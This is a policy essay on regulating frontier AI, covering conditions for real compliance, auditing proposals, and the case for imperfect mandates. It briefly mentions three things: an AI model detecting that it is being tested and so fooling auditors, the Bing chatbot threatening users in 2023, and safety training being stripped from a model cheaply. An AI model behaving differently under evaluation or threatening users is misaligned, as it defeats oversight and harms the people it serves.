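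Krawiec relied on other people's studies, so her argument rests largely on a lack of evidence that the programs work. Later research is somewhat more favorable. Firms with certain kinds of compliance systems had fewer violations, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Building Better Compliance*, a law review article, still calls what researchers know about corporate legal behavior "much too scant".

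### Six conditions

Together, the AI cases and the older evidence suggest six conditions for substantive compliance. The EU's high-risk duties and SB 813 haven't started, so only the other four sets of rules can be judged against these conditions.

| Condition | China | New York City | State frontier laws | EU general-purpose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company neither chooses nor pays the checker | Partly, since officials also test | No | No for Illinois's auditors | Yes, when the AI Office checks |
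| The checker sees non-public evidence | Yes | Often not, because vendors hold it | Illinois only, from 2028 | Yes |
| Someone compares the paperwork with real behavior and incidents | Partly, by testing answers | No | Partly, through narrow incident reports | Partly, through incident reports and evaluations |
| An official can reject an inadequate plan or result | Yes | No | No | Yes, by requesting corrections |
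| Revision follows a schedule | For questions and keywords | No | Yearly advice in California, from 2027 | Partly, through reviews |
| Breaking the rule costs more than following it | Probably, if the model can't launch | No | Doubtful for the largest developers | Untested |

The first and third conditions have the strongest evidence, because the Gujarat experiment changed both and measured the effects on emissions. A study of credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite also supports the first condition. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The Volkswagen scandal supports the third condition, since researchers found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road.

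The evidence that adequate penalties and the power to reject a plan matter is more indirect. Enforcement helped clean up the Charles River, and in Gujarat the plants that faced the worst penalties cut their pollution most. The board there could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so a truthful report of high pollution had consequences. If no official had been able to act on the report, it could have had an effect only through publicity.

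Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how likely it is:

expected penalty = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

In New York City, one continuing violation can cost an employer up to $547,500 a year. If the employer thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being caught, its expected penalty is about $27,000, much less than it could lose in a discrimination lawsuit after a bad audit. In California, a developer with a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum $1 million penalty has an expected penalty of $500,000. If it had promised to delay a dangerous model and the delay would cost more than that, it would save money by breaking the promise.

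Access to non-public evidence is a plausible factor almost by definition, because auditors can't check evidence they can't see. But none of these studies varied access while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much access is enough. Scheduled revision has the weakest support. American meat inspection shows what can happen without it, and China's monthly updates show its limits.

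China meets more of the conditions than New York City or the American states do, and its models follow the official line on politics. The conditions can get a company to serve a rule's purpose whether or not that purpose is good.

### Proposals for frontier auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing the leading developers. Its contributors include people from organizations that test AI models, and not all contributors endorse every claim. It covers misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would check it against the law and industry best practice as well as its own promises. This goes beyond the Illinois audits, which a company with a very modest plan can pass.

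The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a broader view of the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
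| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels are useful because "independently audited" can mean almost anything, and a reader who knew an audit's level would at least know how far the auditor had to trust the company. Only the highest level can rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

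Judged against the six conditions, the proposal is strong on access and weaker on payment. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would also choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, which addresses the most common failure in the cases. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but don't settle on one.

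The Gujarat results suggest that changing how auditors are paid should be a priority. Auditors there already had to be certified and rotated, and they could lose their licenses, yet 29 percent of their readings falsely showed compliance. An AI version of the experiment could collect a fee from every large developer, assign auditors at random from a qualified pool, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified auditors, some of whom might be experts in cyberattacks but not in biology. Teams with mixed expertise could help, and Brundage and colleagues already suggest letting auditors form consortia.

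They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit board with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that reform didn't pass. An oversight board could provide repeat checks like Gujarat's, but it would need enough budget to redo some of the work instead of just reading the auditors' files.

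California's AB 1405 is a more modest attempt to regulate auditors. The 2025 version would have required anyone conducting an AI audit under state law to enroll with the Government Operations Agency, which would publish a register and accept reports of misconduct. A similar register could have helped in New York City, where applicants and researchers had trouble judging who was a legitimate auditor. A register makes auditors easier to find and complain about, but it doesn't change who pays for the audit, and in the Gujarat experiment some auditors misreported even though all of them were certified.

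### How specific each requirement should be

*From Principles to Rules* addresses how to decide, before an audit, what the auditor should check. For each safety practice, policymakers would ask how specific the requirement can sensibly be and who should fill in the details. The chapter recommends starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and outsiders closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Requirements would become more specific as people learn what works. One of the chapter's examples of a specific rule, a duty to fine-tune models with RLHF, shows why it matters to start with principles.

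The American states have adopted the flexible part of this approach without much of the oversight. Under SB 53, for example, the developer largely oversees itself. Coglianese and Crum, who also favor flexible rules, compare such rules to a dog's leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it firmly.

It can also be hard to tell how specific a law is. Coglianese and Crum treat the AI Act's rule on the "statistical properties" of data as an example of a fixed requirement. Pouget and Zuhdi quote the same rule to show how open-ended the Act is. Both readings make sense, because the Act makes the duty binding but leaves most of what the duty requires to be defined in a standard.

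*From Principles to Rules* bases its recommendation on seven assumptions and says that relying more on rules might be better if some of them are wrong. The cases support several, including that safety practices are immature and that developers' interests differ from the public's. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. New York City's agency missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found at the same companies. Officials can evidently do this work, but a law that gives it to an unprepared agency may get worse results than a crude rule that any inspector can apply.

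### Can auditors keep up?

AI auditors face a problem that Gujarat's auditors didn't, because what they measure keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts with software.

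An annual audit like the one in Illinois can't do this alone. If a developer revised its legal framework as often as Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in the first half of 2026, the auditor would have around ten versions to check each year. The auditor could still establish whether the developer had kept the promises it was making at the time, but the developer might have replaced the model by then.

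Expertise is also scarce. Most of the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer or used to, so a long waiting period before they can become auditors protects independence but leaves fewer qualified auditors. AI tools could process far more evidence than people can, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using them to summarize material that is too sensitive to share. But an auditor that relies on the developer's own model for this may miss the same problems the model does.

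Gujarat's repeat checks worked because both teams measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and standard procedures. For AI, a second team would need access to the same version of the model and a test that gives similar results whoever runs it. That is realistic for many questions about a model's knowledge or refusals. It is much less realistic for a model that can detect when it is being tested, since two careful teams could get exactly the same results and both be wrong.

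## The case for an imperfect mandate

No AI rule now in force fully meets the six conditions for substantive compliance. Defenders of imperfect mandates argue that a flawed mandate should be compared with having no mandate, because a legislature that rejects a flawed one rarely passes a perfect one instead. Companies then go on deciding for themselves how careful to be, while competing with rivals that may be less careful. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because of this competition. Unlike a promise, which a company can drop whenever it likes, even a flawed law stays in force until someone changes it in public.

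In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the "nirvana approach" of comparing a real institution with an ideal one instead of with other real ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites him while arguing against new AI laws, on the grounds that the officials who enforce them have biases, careers to protect and incomplete information. That objection is fair, but developers without a mandate have the same limitations, so Demsetz's test doesn't favor either side in advance.

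### Who wants to act and who wants to wait

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments should regulate early because competition pushes companies to release systems too soon. It cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. By its account, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' cars. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, acknowledges a strong temptation to wait until the technology's direction is clearer, but warns that serious harm may come first.

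Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the most careful case for acting early. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

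Some people would rather wait to regulate AI. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors ask for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies. Dickinson goes furthest and argues that courts can handle most problems with the general law on fraud, injury and contracts, which works for any technology.

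Apart from Dickinson, the two sides are closer than they seem. Bommasani's group also supports registering models and reporting incidents, though it doesn't specify a role for regulators. None of these writers defends a law like the hypothetical one that defined alignment as RLHF. They mostly disagree about whether governments should require companies to document and disclose what they do while the methods are still changing.

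### A floor under the least careful developer

One argument for a mandate is that it sets a minimum for developers that would otherwise do very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two careful developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent:

| What changes | Chance of at least one disaster |
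|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% |
| Both careful developers halve their risk | 10.9% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 6.9% |

A crude rule that affects only the careless developer can therefore do more good than a sophisticated one that improves the others. But the argument assumes the careless developer can cause as much harm as the careful ones. If only the leading companies can build the most dangerous models, and they already exceed the minimum, the rule will do little to reduce the worst risks. The July 2026 incidents involved two leading developers, both of which already had safety frameworks.

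### A duty that everyone shares

A second argument is that an equal duty makes safety less of a competitive handicap. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled this as a race between two developers for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If p is the probability of that disaster, two conditions determine what happens when the prize is close:

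safety is better for the two developers together if p > 1 − 1/s

developers tend to settle on safety by themselves only if p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, an enforced duty helps because both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to rush. Above 78 percent, developers are careful anyway. Below 33 percent, penalties for taking risks reduce the total benefit, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

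In this model, a disaster harms only the developers. If it also harmed other people, the lower threshold would fall and a duty would be worthwhile in more cases. Regulators also rarely know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues describe this as a double bind, because nobody can predict a technology's effects until they appear, and by then it may be too late to control them.

Their solution is a conditional pledge. Developers may promise to act safely if their rival promises too, and only those that break the promise face a penalty. In the model, this works at every level of risk. The state laws on frontier AI also penalize broken promises, but they don't make one company's promise depend on another's. Anthropic's dropped pledge suggests this omission may matter.

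Checkbox compliance weakens the argument about equal duties, because the duty is equal only if someone can tell a careful test from a superficial one. If a careful company spends $50 million on a required test and its rival satisfies the inspector for $1 million, the careful company still has a $49 million disadvantage.

### Whether a mandate produces evidence

Defenders also expect a mandate to create the regulators, auditors and records that a better rule will need. Companies have reasons not to create those records themselves. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to Casper and colleagues. They also quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a danger in an email, an opposing lawyer could later use it in court. Without a mandate, a legislature may wait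 a long time for evidence.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, including registering the most advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make empty documents riskier for the developer. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, since the worst likely result is that a few companies do unnecessary paperwork.

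That is plausible for registration, but some of the other duties cost more, and a mandate doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Researchers learned a lot about auditing from New York City's audits, but not whether discrimination had fallen. California keeps incident reports confidential, even though Carnegie's report treats producing evidence for later laws as one of SB 53's main purposes.

Regulators can also learn from a vague duty. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act combines legal pressure with uncertainty, which gives the groups it affects room to negotiate what its abstract requirements mean. If so, the EU delayed some of this learning when it postponed the high-risk duties.

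*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a compromise between acting and waiting. People can learn about a technology by using more of it or by taking time to study it, and a regulator rarely knows which will teach it more. The paper proves that a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, adjusted as people learn, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later. Such a cap wouldn't lock in any oversight method, but legislators would have to decide how to measure the "scale" of an AI system, and computing thresholds show how difficult that is.

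### One law that improved and one that didn't

The last argument is that amending a law is easier than passing the first one. American drug regulation supports this. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished false labels but didn't require anyone to show that a drug was safe. In 1937, a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Inspectors could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. But the weak law had created an agency whose inspectors could track down the bottles. A year later, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

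This is a qualified success, since it took 32 years and a disaster to achieve. Dickinson also argues that the agency became too cautious because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the people who die waiting for a good one.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is a counterexample. It is an anti-hacking law, not strictly a safety rule, but it shows how a crude definition can last. Congress wrote it when few people used computers, and made it an offense to exceed one's "authorized access" to certain machines. In 1996, Congress extended the law to nearly any computer connected to the internet. On a broad reading, an employee who broke company policy by checking a personal account at work could be committing a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three, after lower courts had disagreed about it for years.

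Congress had little trouble amending this law, but it widened the law without fixing the vague phrase. Dickinson presents the case as a warning against laws for specific technologies. It is also a warning against relying on courts to keep the law current, since they took 35 years to settle what two words meant, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

### What a weak mandate can cost

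A weak mandate can make people feel safer than they are. CFG favors early intervention but notes that required tests before release can lose relevance when someone modifies a model or when it keeps learning in use. It reports that researchers removed a model's safety training for as little as $200. A certificate issued before that change would still look valid to a customer, who might have been more careful without it.

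Compliance can also divert people from better safety work. Dickinson argues that compliance officers often demand more than the law does because they may take the blame if something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is a light burden, and that leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding items on their list. Their reply is stronger for documents than for fixed methods. If reviewing a million AI judgments takes 18.5 working years, a law that requires it could tie up staff who would otherwise look for new failures. And if developers already do what the law requires, the law's main benefit is to prevent them from quietly stopping.

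*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that detailed mandates can freeze early assumptions into law. Mandates may also give large companies an advantage. The paper summarizes the economist George Stigler's 1971 explanation that a few companies with a lot at stake have more reason to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. Even a rule that companies did not influence can favor large ones. A compliance bill of $2 million is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20 percent for one that earns $10 million.

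Legislatures can exempt small companies, as the state laws on frontier AI mostly do, but then the minimum requirements may not cover the least careful developer. Incumbents don't always want more regulation. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 people who signed Bommasani's call for evidence had ties to for-profit companies, and that the article didn't disclose those ties.

A weak law can also block a stronger one. In November 2025, months before Illinois passed its law, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as the model for a federal standard. It quoted Governor Newsom's description of the bill as one that "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and prohibited stricter state laws, Illinois would lose its annual audits before they began.

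So far, SB 53 has worked more like a first step, since New York and Illinois both used the same template and added to it. The danger comes mainly from a clause that stops other governments from going further, and a legislature can leave that clause out.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Even if all these objections are right, a weak rule might still make products a little safer. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak rule can make them less safe, even if every company obeys it.

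The model has a regulator and two companies. The "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and the "specialist" turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies then agree on how to share revenue. The generalist brings the technology to safety level a, and the specialist raises it to b, the level of the finished product. Safer products earn more, but each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version:

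generalist's profit = share × b − a²

specialist's profit = (1 − share) × b − (b − a)²

Here "share" is the part of the revenue that the generalist receives. If the companies split it evenly and there is no rule, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Applying the formulas to different rules gives:

| Minimum safety required | Generalist contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
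|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 from the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the generalist, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second and third rows show the backfiring effect. Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because the specialist won't compensate if the generalist does nothing. Once the law requires 0.38 from the specialist, the generalist can stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.38 alone or leave the market. The required level is below what the companies were already achieving, yet safety falls by almost a quarter.

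Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their worked example, the companies also renegotiate the split after the rule appears, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but if the companies split revenue evenly, it leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies work better. Each company pays for its own safety work but shares the revenue, so without a rule both do too little. They could agree to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking the agreement. A law that binds both makes the agreement credible, and both earn more than they would without a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

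The model applies only partly to oversight mandates. In the model, safety is one number that the regulator can measure perfectly, and companies actually reach the required level. A law that requires a method or a written plan has no such number. Checkbox compliance would make the backfiring worse. If the specialist could reach 0.38 on paper while still contributing only 0.25, and the generalist had stopped contributing, the product's real safety would be 0.25.

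New York City's bias audit law comes closest to the dangerous case, because it puts a weak duty on employers and none on software vendors. The model predicts that vendors would do less of their own work on fairness, but nobody appears to have measured whether they did. The EU's AI Act is closer to the better case, since it will eventually bind both vendors and employers.

### How long the benefit lasts

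Laufer and colleagues' model leaves out time, but the worry about premature standardization is mainly about rules that begin well and go out of date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mandate produces 20 units of benefit a year for two years, then becomes outdated and does 5 units of harm a year. The 40 units of benefit from the first two years would be cancelled by 40 units of harm over the next eight, leaving a net benefit of zero after ten years.

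If people trust the outdated rule and take fewer precautions of their own, the harm might be 20 units a year. The 40 units would then be gone in two years, four years after the mandate began.

Now suppose that an update restores the full benefit for another two years. If the gap is the number of years between the rule going out of date and the update:

average gain per year = (40 − yearly cost × gap) / (2 + gap)

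| Gap before each update | Outdated rule costs 5 a year | Outdated rule costs 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| 41 months | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| 8 years | 0 | −12 |

The first two gaps match the time that China's service standard and the EU's first AI Act standard took. The mandate is worth having in both columns at the Chinese speed, but at the European speed it does harm if it also creates false reassurance.

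The table assumes that officials start updating the rule only once it is outdated. If they start on the day the rule takes effect, a 41-month process leaves a gap of only 17 months, and even the costlier rule gains 3.4 units a year. A fixed date for starting the revision can therefore matter as much as a faster procedure.

Waiting can still be better in this example if it produces a more durable rule. A law passed two years later that worked for five years would yield 100 units before it went out of date, compared with 40 for the early one. But the later law will last longer only if someone learns something useful in the meantime, and companies that don't have to disclose anything may not provide the evidence.

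### When each side is right

The case for acting early is strongest when the harm could be severe or irreversible and the duty doesn't depend on a particular method. Keeping logs, reporting incidents and disclosing test results will probably remain useful after today's tests are obsolete. The duty should also apply to every company that can shift safety work onto someone else. An official should have the power to update it and a deadline for starting.

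Those who would wait are right to oppose a law that names a method researchers are still changing, particularly if only the legislature can amend it. The hypothetical RLHF law is a clear example. They also have a good case when the likely harm is small and reversible and the people affected can find out about it and sue, because general law may then be enough. Their case is much weaker for a catastrophe, because a court can award damages only after the harm is done.

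SB 53 falls between these cases. It is arguably better than nothing as a state law that other states can exceed, since it requires some disclosure and doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard. If it became the national maximum, it would have to be better than the laws it displaced, and Illinois has already passed a stronger one.
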